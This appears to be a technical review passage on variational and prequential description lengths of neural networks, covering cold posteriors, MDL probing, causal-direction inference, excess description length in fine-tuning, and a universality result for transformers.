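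Dividing the objective by $\beta$ restores the full KL term and multiplies the misfit by $1/\beta$. For discrete labels and $\beta$ below 1, the result is the length of a valid but wasteful code. If the network gives two possible labels probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the code for $\beta = 1/2$ uses $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.1^2 = 0.01$ instead. These sum to 0.82, so the Kraft inequality holds and 18% of the probability goes unused. With $\beta = 2$, the square roots sum to 1.26, so no valid code has the corresponding lengths. Without the division, the objective for $\beta = 2$ exceeds the variational code length, so a code can have that length, but the objective counts every bit of the weights twice.

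For real-valued labels, the division can fail even when $\beta$ is below 1, because a probability density can exceed one. For example, the square of a normal density with standard deviation 0.1 integrates to 2.8.

Whatever $\beta$ was used in training, one can compute a proper code length afterwards by giving the KL term full weight. In the example, the $q$ found with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a message 1.0 bit longer than the exact posterior does. A schedule that raises $\beta$ gradually to 1, like those of Hinton and van Camp and of Louizos and colleagues, is therefore only a way to search for a good $q$.

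Theoretical results give some guidance on how small $\beta$ must be in a wide network. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) recommends a value proportional to the number of observations divided by the number of hidden units, which balances the misfit and the KL term when the output is an average over the units. Zhang and Randrianarisoa study linear networks with the $1/\sqrt M$ scaling and let $\beta$ shrink as a power of the width. The table gives the limits for one test input in their simulated data set of 40 observations.

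| How $\beta$ shrinks with width $M$ | Average prediction | Variance of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $M^{-1/4}$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| $M^{-1/2}$, best constant | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| $M^{-3/4}$ | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| $M^{-1}$, best constant | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| $M^{-5/4}$ | 2.05 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, $\beta = 1$ | 1.03 | 0.25 |

The prior has mean 0 and variance 0.50, and the least-squares prediction is 2.05. Rescaling the KL term can recover either the mean or the variance of the exact posterior, but Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no schedule of this form recovers both.

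### Cold posteriors

If the mean-field family were the only problem, more accurate inference would make rescaling unnecessary. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by drawing weights from the posterior with a Monte Carlo method instead of fitting a factorised $q$. They changed the posterior's temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

A posterior with $T$ below 1 is called cold. Cooling differs slightly from rescaling the KL term, because it also sharpens the prior. A variational version of the cold posterior minimises

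$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(w)\big] - T\,\text{entropy}(q),$$

so cooling reduces the reward for a wide $q$ and leaves the prior's penalty on large weights at full strength. The factor $\beta$ reduces both.

With the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved the predictions, and even $T = 0.0001$ did better than $T = 1$. Temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best with a text classifier for IMDB film reviews. At $T = 1$, both models predicted worse than a single network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler on small networks with data generated from the prior, and $T = 1$ was best in that test, as theory requires. They therefore looked for the cause in the prior or the likelihood. Under their prior, $N(0,1)$ for every weight, a typical random network assigned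 most images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues disagreed in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate sampling method, which required computation equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. At $T = 1$, the posterior predicted better than both ordinary training and an ensemble of separately trained networks. When they reran the code by Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared, and they called the effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation". Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, since the text model did not use it. Izmailov and colleagues found $T = 1$ best on IMDB too, but with a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1 and a different sampler.

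### How many observations the misfit should contain

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training images. Wenzel and colleagues flipped images at random and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 162 versions of each image. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images become 8.1 million, so it is no longer obvious how many terms the misfit should have. Training usually draws one version of each image per pass and scales the misfit to 50,000 labels. Osawa and colleagues instead multiplied that count by 5 or 10, which is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 1/5 or 1/10.

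A description length counts 50,000 labels, one for each original image. The receiver knows that all versions of an image share a label, so the sender transmits it once. Counting all 8.1 million versions would include each label 162 times. The sender can code the label with the network's predicted probabilities averaged over the versions. Averaging the log-probabilities instead, as ordinary training does, also gives a valid code, but never a shorter one. The augmented images do show that shifts and flips leave the label unchanged, but this was known before anyone saw the labels, so it belongs in the prior or the architecture.

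*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models curation by supposing that an image enters a data set only if $S$ people independently give it the same label. The probability that all $S$ people choose label $y$ is $p(y \mid x, w)^S$, which is the likelihood in a posterior with $\beta = 1/S$. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the 18% that seemed wasted is the probability that two labellers disagree. Curation removes the images they disagree on, so a code for the remaining labels doesn't need to reserve that 18%.

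### Which explanation holds

The curated-labels account implies that the usual likelihood is wrong for these data sets. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors are also wrong, since they expect far more label noise than benchmarks like MNIST and CIFAR contain. For discrete labels and $\beta$ below 1, a little algebra connects the two views:

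$$p(D \mid w)^{1/\beta}\,p(w) = \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^{1/\beta}}{Z_i(w)} \;\times\; p(w)\prod_i Z_i(w), \qquad Z_i(w) = \sum_y p(y \mid x_i, w)^{1/\beta}.$$

The fractions are proper label probabilities and are sharper than the original ones. The remaining factor, once normalised, is a prior that favours weights with confident predictions. It depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so the sender and receiver could agree on it in advance. The rescaled posterior is therefore the exact posterior of a different model.

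Wilson and Izmailov, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), are therefore not surprised that cooling helps when the model is misspecified. They also claim that changing the likelihood alone turns a cold posterior into an ordinary one. Wenzel and colleagues reject this claim, and in the formula above the prior has to change as well. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits. *Priors Matter*, a 2025 paper on Bayesian deep Q-learning, cites a proof that temperature doesn't affect predictions when the sample is large and certain other conditions hold.

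Recent work suggests that the approximation is a cause of the cold posterior effect in mean-field networks. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers without data augmentation, using seven inference methods and up to four families of prior. The prior family hardly mattered. Mean-field methods, including IVON, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while methods that represent the posterior by a set of interacting networks showed a weak one. Since the effect appeared without augmentation, augmentation cannot be the only cause. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled way. Their experiments kept each prior's scale fixed, so they do not rule out a badly scaled prior as a cause.

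Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, explain how a factorised $q$ produces the effect in linear regression, even with a correct prior and likelihood. Such a $q$ is too narrow on average over the weights, but its predictions for inputs like the training data are too uncertain. Suppose every training input points in the direction in which all $P$ weights count equally, each weight has prior variance 1, and the data add a precision of 100 along that direction. For a unit-length input in that direction, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is $1/101$, or 0.0099. The mean-field variance is $1/(1+100/P)$, which is 0.020 for two weights and 0.91 for 1,024, almost as large as the prior variance of 1.

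Cooling multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$ and leaves the mean of $q$ unchanged, so a temperature of about 0.011 gives exactly the right predictions here. For an input at right angles to the training data, the exact variance is still 1, but the same cooling would reduce the mean-field variance to 0.0099. In regression tests on real data with 500 fixed features, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 came closest to the exact posterior on inputs like the training data. For inputs outside that range, the best temperatures were higher, often above 1.

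## Measured code lengths of neural networks

When the KL term has full weight, the variational objective is a code length, so we can compare it with the lengths of other codes for the same labels. Blier and Ollivier made this comparison for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The receiver already has the images, and each code must supply the labels and whatever the receiver needs to know about the network. One kbit is 1,000 bits.

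| Code | MNIST labels (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
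| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures count the bits for the weights but not for the labels. This matters most for the random-subspace code, in which 290 trained numbers and a shared random seed determine all the weights of the MNIST network. At 32 bits each, these numbers take 9,280 bits. Encoding the labels would take about another 47 kbits if the network were right 90% of the time and equally confident in every answer.

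For the variational code, Blier and Ollivier used a mean-field normal $q$ and a normal prior with standard deviation 0.05, the width that gave the shortest codes. Their paper gives two versions of some results. For MNIST, the main table lists 22.2 kbits and 98.2% accuracy, while the text and an appendix table list 24.1 kbits and 95.5%. For CIFAR-10, the length is 89.0 kbits throughout, but the accuracy is 66.5% in the main table and 61.6% elsewhere. The shortest variational codes came from small convolutional networks according to the text, but from fully connected ones according to the appendix. With either set of figures, the prequential code is less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10.

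### Prequential coding in practice

An exact prequential code for MNIST would require training the network about 60,000 times. Blier and Ollivier sent the labels in blocks instead, so they had to train it only 13 times.

1. The sender transmits the first 8 labels with the uniform code, at 3.32 bits each.
2. Both sides train a network on these labels, using the same random seed.
3. The sender encodes the next 8 labels with the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes them.
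4. Both sides train again from the start on all 16 labels, and the new network encodes the next 16.
5. The number of labels sent keeps doubling until a network trained on 32,768 labels encodes the remaining 27,232.

The total of 4.10 kbits, or 0.07 bits per label, depends on how well the network predicts after every amount of training data. It doesn't include predictions from a network trained on all 60,000 labels.

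Large networks encode the first blocks poorly because they overfit the few examples available and make confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. Model switching avoids much of this early excess. The sender tries several models on each block, uses whichever gives the shortest code, and tells the receiver which one. With four models and 14 blocks, identifying the choices takes about 28 bits.

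Switching between the uniform code, a small convolutional network and two versions of a large one shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. With a single network and a choice only of how long to train it, the code was 34.9 kbits long. The network at the end of training was the same, so almost a quarter of the original length was due to the coding strategy.

### Random labels

Ordinary training can fit even random labels perfectly, so a low training error does not show that a network has learned a pattern. Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random digits and trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on the variational objective. The code length settled at the length of the uniform code, and the KL term fell to zero. With the true labels, the same network compressed the data, and the KL term made up about half of the code length.

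No code could have done much better on the random labels, because any code fixed in advance shortens only a tiny fraction of sequences by more than a few bits. Memorising the labels in the weights would lower the misfit, but the KL term would almost certainly rise by at least about as much. Leaving $q$ at the prior keeps the KL term at zero, and a narrow prior already gives nearly uniform predictions.

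Very wide mean-field networks return to the prior even on real data, so a KL term of zero does not always mean that the labels are random. The test is informative because the same network compressed the true labels.

### Why the variational code was so long

The variational code is built to minimise description length, so Blier and Ollivier were surprised that it did so much worse than the prequential code. Part of the difference may come from the networks, because they reported the best network for each code. On CIFAR-10, the prequential code used a 13-layer convolutional network with dropout, batch normalisation and data augmentation, while the variational code used a much smaller network. The comparison between codes is fair, but it does not measure how many bits the KL term adds for a given network.

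They suggest three explanations: the optimiser may have missed the best $q$, the mean-field family may contain no good $q$, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long. They doubt that the prior is to blame, since normal priors of various widths gave similar results.

Poor optimisation is a plausible explanation, because mean-field training often converges slowly or leaves hidden units switched off. IVON later trained an accurate ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the KL term at full weight, but high accuracy does not guarantee a short code. The network has about 25 million weights, and the ImageNet labels take 12.8 million bits with the uniform code. If the KL term averaged half a bit per weight, it would use up the entire possible saving.

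The restriction to a mean-field $q$ has the most support, since redundant weights inflate its KL term more in larger networks. This fits Blier and Ollivier's finding that the variational code favoured smaller networks than cross-validation would have chosen based on held-out accuracy.

Testing the third explanation requires predictions from the exact posterior. The Bayesian code length can be written as a sum over the labels,

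$$-\log p(D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all earlier labels}),$$

so it is also a prequential code, in which the posterior makes each prediction. It can be longer than the code built from trained networks only if the posterior predicts worse on at least some blocks. The results of Izmailov and colleagues on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where the posterior beat ordinary training without augmentation, count against the third explanation for the last blocks. The posterior could still do worse after a few hundred labels, or worse than a network trained with augmentation.

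None of these results shows how much of the gap each cause accounts for, but they do show why a large KL term does not mean that a network is complex. Another $q$ or another code may give a much shorter length, because the variational length is an upper bound on the Bayesian length and the Bayesian code is only one way to send the labels. A length of 22.2 kbits proves only that 22.2 kbits are enough to send the labels.

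### Probing language representations

Researchers often test what a language model represents by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. If the probe can predict each word's part of speech, for instance, the activations seem to contain that information. But a large probe may memorise which tag goes with which word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore scores probes by the code length of the labels instead of by accuracy.

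Voita and Titov used ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and about 950,000 words with part-of-speech tags. They also ran a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Unlike Blier and Ollivier's random digits, these tags can be learned, but only by memorising each word's tag. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context.

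| ELMo layer | Tags | Probe accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Prequential code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet both codes took many more bits for the random tags. Most of the extra length was in the part of the code that describes the probe. When ten probe sizes were tested at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but both codes were shorter for the real tags at all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 but did not change their order by code length.

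In the table, the prequential code is only 6–17% longer than the variational code, whereas Blier and Ollivier found it far shorter. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo, on seven language tasks, with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. The prequential and variational code lengths were within a quarter of each other in every case except one, on a task with only 6,851 training examples.

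Both codes used the same probe architecture, so the comparison avoids one difference that complicates the image results. Voita and Titov suggest that Blier and Ollivier's poor variational codes may be due to their particular variational method. Voita and Titov used the method of Louizos and colleagues, which can remove whole units. For the real tags at layer 1, this cut the probe from about two million weights to about 40,000. The method also gives each unit's weights a shared scale, which allows some dependence between them that a fully factorised $q$ does not.

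The agreement therefore suggests that a variational code need not be long, but it does not identify the cause of the earlier gap, since the data and the networks differed too. The absolute lengths also need some caution because Voita and Titov describe their priors only as sparsity-inducing. If they used the log-uniform prior, the KL term is defined only up to a constant. The probe starts with about 3,000 scales, so a shift of one bit per scale would change each variational length by about 3 kbits, which is too little to affect the comparison between real and random tags.

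### Inferring causal direction

Code lengths can also help decide which of two related quantities causes the other. With paired measurements of altitude and temperature, for example, we can describe the altitudes first and then the temperatures given the altitudes, or start with the temperatures. One theory of causal inference postulates that the description that starts with the cause is shorter, if length means Kolmogorov complexity. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, replace this uncomputable quantity with a variational code length.

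COMIC, the method of Tran and colleagues, trains two small networks, one to predict $y$ from $x$ and one to predict $x$ from $y$. Each has 20 hidden units and outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The method first rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, then encodes the supposed cause with a standard normal distribution. The length of that code depends only on the sum of squares, which is the same for both variables, so the decision depends on which network has the shorter variational code.

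They tested COMIC on twelve synthetic benchmarks and on 99 of the Tübingen pairs, a collection of real measurements with known causal directions. The table gives the share of correct answers on seven of these thirteen benchmarks. COMIC scored at least 99% on the other six.

| Benchmark | COMIC, 20 hidden units | Best other method | COMIC, 500 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen (real data) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
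| SIM | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SIM-c (with a hidden common cause) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| SIM-ln (low noise) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| CE-Cha | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| CE-Net | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| CE-Multi | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The KL term contributes to these results. When Tran and colleagues trained the same networks on the misfit alone, accuracy fell substantially on the harder benchmarks. But the term is useful only in small networks. On the Tübingen pairs, accuracy was still 0.87 with 50 hidden units, but 0.78 with 100 and 0.64 with 500. Tran and colleagues connect this decline to the tendency of wide mean-field networks to ignore the data, and they recommend at most 50 hidden units for problems of this kind.

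Their objective is also not quite a complete code length. They give the prior of every connection weight its own width and train these widths together with $q$, without counting the bits needed to send them. With the prior mean fixed at zero and the best possible width, one weight contributes

$$\frac12\log\Big(1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

so the KL term does not vanish as it would if the prior's mean were free as well. Both networks have 60 such widths, so the missing bits should largely cancel when the method compares the two directions. They would matter if someone read either length as the complexity of a network.

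### Excess description length

Recent measurements of language models mostly use the prequential code, because the training loss already provides most of the information needed to compute it. If a model makes a single pass through its data, the code length of each batch is the model's loss on that batch before training on it. The sum of these losses is the prequential code length of the whole data set.

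Subtracting the data's code length under the final model from its prequential code length gives an estimate for the model alone. Blier and Ollivier interpreted this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data, and Voita and Titov used it to split their prequential code into data and model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the loss curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that training finds quickly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the same estimate and calls it useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), however, proves that prequential regret is an upper bound on a description length for the weights.

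Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new data instead. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_{i-1}) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(w^*),$$

where $w_{i-1}$ are the weights before training on example $i$, $w^*$ are the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on a test set.

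Suppose a model trains on 1,000 random digits. Its predictions are no better than chance, so the prequential length is about 3,322 bits. If the model then memorises the digits in further passes, their code length under the final model is close to zero, and subtracting this from the prequential length gives about 3,322 bits for the model. The test loss is still 3.32 bits per digit, so the EDL is zero. Both results are reasonable, since the weights store about 3,322 bits about the training digits, but none of it helps predict new digits.

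Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero on average for random labels, but their argument assumes that memorising leaves the test loss at chance level. Overconfidence raises the test loss, which can make EDL negative. They show that EDL is non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data, and they note that training too long can violate this condition. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so it is not a property of the final network alone.

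They use EDL to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a language model a new skill from fine-tuning that elicits a skill it already has. Their paper previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion weights. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an existing skill, but first rose when it taught a new one. Randomly permuting the labels brought EDL close to zero.

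The experiments also suggest how much information a small set of trainable weights can absorb. With methods such as LoRA, performance fell well below that of full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded about 0.01–0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicited skills and about 1 bit for new ones. With a million trainable weights, these thresholds are about 10–100 kbits for elicited skills and 1,000 kbits for new ones. Donoway and colleagues present the thresholds as empirical and leave the explanation for them as an open question.

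*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can elicit a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the skill. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained and a fully fine-tuned model. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 3,200 bits.

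These totals are small partly because the sender and receiver already share the pretrained model, so its description is not counted. The same issue arises when a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2025) that the sum of the model's next-token losses is a prequential code length, with the pretrained model as the learning algorithm. A complete description of the data must also include that algorithm, since a model that had memorised the data set in pretraining would get a code length near zero. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore train their models on many data sets, which makes any one of them harder to memorise.

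## A different asymptotic guarantee, for transformers

Every variational code length so far depends on the prior chosen for the weights. A network that computes something simple can still have a large KL term if the prior makes its weights improbable. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask whether some choice of prior avoids this for every data set. They prove that transformers have a variational objective whose minimum exceeds that of any two-part code by at most a constant, provided the network has enough layers and enough room for its input. This guarantee holds for any fixed set of labels as the network's time and memory grow, whereas the large-sample expansion fixes the network and lets the data grow.

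### Kolmogorov complexity and its additive constant

A million alternating zeros and ones have a low Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ because a short program with a loop can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Similarly, $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the function $f$ for every input.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Kolmogorov noted that some languages are nevertheless optimal, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* A program in one general-purpose language also runs in another if an interpreter precedes it. If the interpreter takes 50,000 bits, switching languages lengthens the shortest program for any string by at most 50,000 bits. This limit is the same for all strings, so the added length hardly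 matters for very long ones, but it can exceed the length of the original program for short ones.

$K$ is uncomputable because some programs never halt and no general test identifies them. Shaw and colleagues therefore also use a bounded version, $K_{T,R}$, for a machine $T$ that can run any program. It counts only programs that halt within $R_t$ steps and use at most $R_s$ memory cells on any tape. As the bounds grow, $K_{T,R}$ falls to $K$, up to a constant.

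In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives an argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, for why a limit of this kind is needed. For any computable method that predicts the next binary digit, one can build a sequence by always adding a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The method then needs at least a million bits to encode a million digits, but a short program that contains the method can print the whole sequence. Any code built on a transformer of fixed size is computable, so it must fail badly on some data.

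### Universal and asymptotically optimal codes

In the two-part codes that Shaw and colleagues study, each hypothesis $h$ comes from a countable set, such as all weight vectors at some finite precision. A fixed rule maps $h$ to a function $f_h$ that scores every possible label, and these scores determine the label probabilities.

A two-part code is universal if its shortest total never exceeds that of any other two-part code by more than a constant, which may depend on the two codes but not on the data. To construct one, take computer programs as the hypotheses and give a program of length $|z|$ the prior weight $2^{-|z|}$. Up to a constant, the shortest total for labels $Y$ given inputs $X$ is then

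$$C_{\text{two-part}} = \min_f \big[K(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X, f)\big].$$

A family of codes, one for each pair of bounds $R$, is asymptotically optimal if each code's shortest total length exceeds this expression, with $K_{T,R}$ in place of $K$, by at most a constant that does not depend on the bounds or the data.

These definitions concern the function a network computes. Many weight settings compute the same function, and the definitions require a short code for only one of them. The others can have codes far longer than $K(f)$, so Shaw and colleagues warn that a universal code may be of little use for comparing networks that were not trained to minimise it.

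Shaw and colleagues call a variational code quasi-universal if its minimum length $L^*_{\text{var}}$, with the KL term and the expected misfit both counted in full, is at most $C_{\text{two-part}}$ plus a constant. Writing $\lesssim$ for "at most, up to a constant that does not depend on the data", they prove for every quasi-universal code that

$$K(Y \mid X) \;\lesssim\; C_{\text{Bayes}} \;\lesssim\; L^*_{\text{var}} \;\lesssim\; C_{\text{two-part}}, \qquad C_{\text{Bayes}} = -\log_2 \sum_f 2^{-K(f)}\, p(Y \mid X, f).$$

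Here $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints all the labels when given all the inputs. It can be far below the other three lengths, because the models predict each label from its own input alone. Suppose a million identical inputs have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A short program can print these labels, but every model must make the same prediction for all the inputs, so encoding the labels with a model needs about a million bits.

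The paper also rewrites the variational length as the KL term minus $\log_2 \mathbb{E}_q[p(Y \mid X, f_h)]$. This replaces an average of logarithms with the logarithm of an average, which gives a smaller number unless all draws from $q$ fit the labels equally well. The smaller number is not a code length. Suppose two weight settings have prior probability 1/2 each, and one assigns probability 1 to label A while the other assigns probability 1 to label B. If the label is A and $q$ gives the matching setting probability 3/4, the KL term is 0.189 bits and the rewritten second term is 0.415 bits, for a total of 0.604. By symmetry, label B gets the same total, and no prefix code has two codewords that short. The correct formula gives a minimum of one bit for each label. This error does not affect the main theorem, because every draw from $q$ in its proof computes the same function, so the two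 formulas agree.

### A Turing machine inside a transformer

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its program tape. Shaw and colleagues build a transformer that imitates a universal Turing machine, using ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights.

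1. The network places $R_s$ extra tokens, called prompt tokens, before the input. Each has an embedding, a list of trainable numbers, and one of these numbers stores a bit of the program as $+1$ or $-1$.
2. Each position in the sequence stands for a tape cell. The attention heads read the current symbols and track the machine's movements between neighbouring cells.
3. The feed-forward part of the layer applies the rule table. One layer carries out one step of the machine, and all layers use the same weights.
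4. When the machine has halted, two further layers convert its output into scores for the labels.

A longer computation therefore needs more layers but no additional weights, and more memory needs only more prompt tokens.

An asymptotically optimal two-part code is then easy to write down. Its prior assigns $2^{-|z|}$ to the network compiled from program $z$, and zero to any network that does not come from a program. Gradient descent cannot use such a prior, because almost every small change to the weights gives a network with probability zero. The paper's second theorem therefore uses a prior and a $q$ that gradient descent can adjust. Both are products of independent mixtures of normal distributions. The prior is fitted, but this time the total includes the bits that describe it.

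All the numbers in one column of the prompt-embedding table share a single mixture as their prior. For a program of length $|z|$, the proof uses the following $q$ and prior.

| Part of the description | $q$ | Prior | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program bits in use | A narrow peak at $+1$ or $-1$ | Half at $+1$, half at $-1$ | $\lvert z\rvert$ |
| Unused program cells | Half at $+1$, half at $-1$ | The same | 0 |
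| Other columns of the prompt embeddings | One fixed value per column | The same | 0 |
| All other weights | Narrow peaks at fixed values | A mixture that covers these values | Constant |
| Parameters of the prior | – | – | Constant |

Each program bit adds exactly one bit to the KL term, because $q$ puts all its probability on a peak where the prior puts half. The machine never reads past the end of the program, so the unused cells can hold random values without changing the output. The KL term is therefore the program length plus a constant. With the best program for the data, the total meets the definition of asymptotic optimality.

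This works only if the prior has two peaks. If the prior is $N(0,1)$ and the sign of a weight encodes the bit, the minimum KL penalty for a normal $q$ is 1.34 bits when the sign is wrong 1% of the time, and 2.28 bits when it is wrong one time in a million.

The constant for the other weights also depends on the shape of the prior. Shaw and colleagues note that one broad component is formally enough for these weights, but then each tenfold narrowing of $q$ adds 3.3 bits per weight. The total stays constant only if longer computations do not require an ever narrower $q$. A prior with equally narrow peaks at the few values that occur avoids this problem.

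Shaw and colleagues also show that if every layer has its own weights, the bound on the description length grows with the number of layers. If the sender always transmits the whole table of prompt embeddings as fixed values, the bound grows with the size of the table, however short the program is. The sender can avoid this by stating the program's length first, which adds only $\log_2 R_s$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million prompt tokens. Storing the program in the feed-forward weights would be closer to how developers usually enlarge transformers. However, in their construction the number of weights then grows with the square of the program's length, and Shaw and colleagues know of no standard compression method that would remove the excess.

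### The parity experiment

To test the objective, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Transformers can usually learn this for the string lengths they were trained on, but they often fail on longer strings. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40.

A poor result could mean that the objective favours the wrong networks or that training fails to minimise it. To find out which, they also built a network by hand with ALTA. It moves along the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at each 1. All the networks had 42 layers, and the variational ones used normal-mixture priors.

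| Starting weights | Objective | KL term (bits) | Training misfit (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. The hand-built one has by far the shortest description and is the only one that works on longer strings, so the objective ranks the networks correctly on this task. The variational network trained from random weights is a poor solution even by its own objective, because its KL term alone is 28 times the 100,000 bits needed to send the 100,000 labels without any model.

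Changing the optimiser from Adam to plain gradient descent did not help. The KL term was still 2.4 million bits, the misfit rose to 158,000 bits, and accuracy on the longer strings was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

The experiment does not test the theorem's limit. The hand-built network computes parity directly in its layers, without imitating a Turing machine, and does not use the prompt tokens. Its 870 bits, plus the bits for the prior's parameters, are an upper bound on the minimum for this architecture. This bound does not show that every network with a short description would generalize to longer strings.

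### A mixture that collapsed to one peak

Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network, which has 16 hidden units and learns to copy four binary digits. All its weights shared one prior, a mixture of three normal distributions. With weights set by hand, the KL term was 98.7 bits and the misfit was zero. The best total from random starting weights was 337 bits, across several strengths of the KL penalty.

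The hand-set weights take only a few distinct values, and the matching prior has a narrow peak at each one. In the trained network, the prior's three components had merged into one broad peak. A prior this broad cannot give short codes to weights that share a value, so the KL term is larger.

Random starting weights may encourage this collapse. They are spread out smoothly, so one broad peak describes them well early in training. Once the prior has that shape, the KL term does little to pull the weights toward separate values. Shaw and colleagues call the collapse one potential cause of failure, but they observed it in the small copying network, so it may not explain what went wrong in the parity transformer.

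The totals for the copying network leave out the prior's parameters. A mixture of three normal distributions has eight free parameters, which take 256 bits at 32 bits each, more than the whole KL term of the hand-set network. Adding these bits to both totals would not change which is shorter, but a "constant" like this can be large relative to the other terms in a small problem.

### What the guarantee leaves open

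The guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, and training from random weights did not get close to that minimum. In *Notes on the Inductive Reasoning Ability of Transformers (approximate MDL perspective)*, Li (2026) proves a bound on a model's total squared prediction error that depends on its slack, the number of bits by which its description exceeds the minimum. In the parity experiment the slack is about 2.8 million bits. A model that gives both labels probability 1/2 everywhere needs only 100,000 bits, so a slack that large does not rule out guessing.

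The constant is a limitation even with perfect training. It covers the rule table of the Turing machine, the prior's parameters and the translation between programming languages, and the proof does not give its value. If the constant were 200,000 bits, the theorem would not guarantee a shorter code for the MNIST labels than the uniform code.

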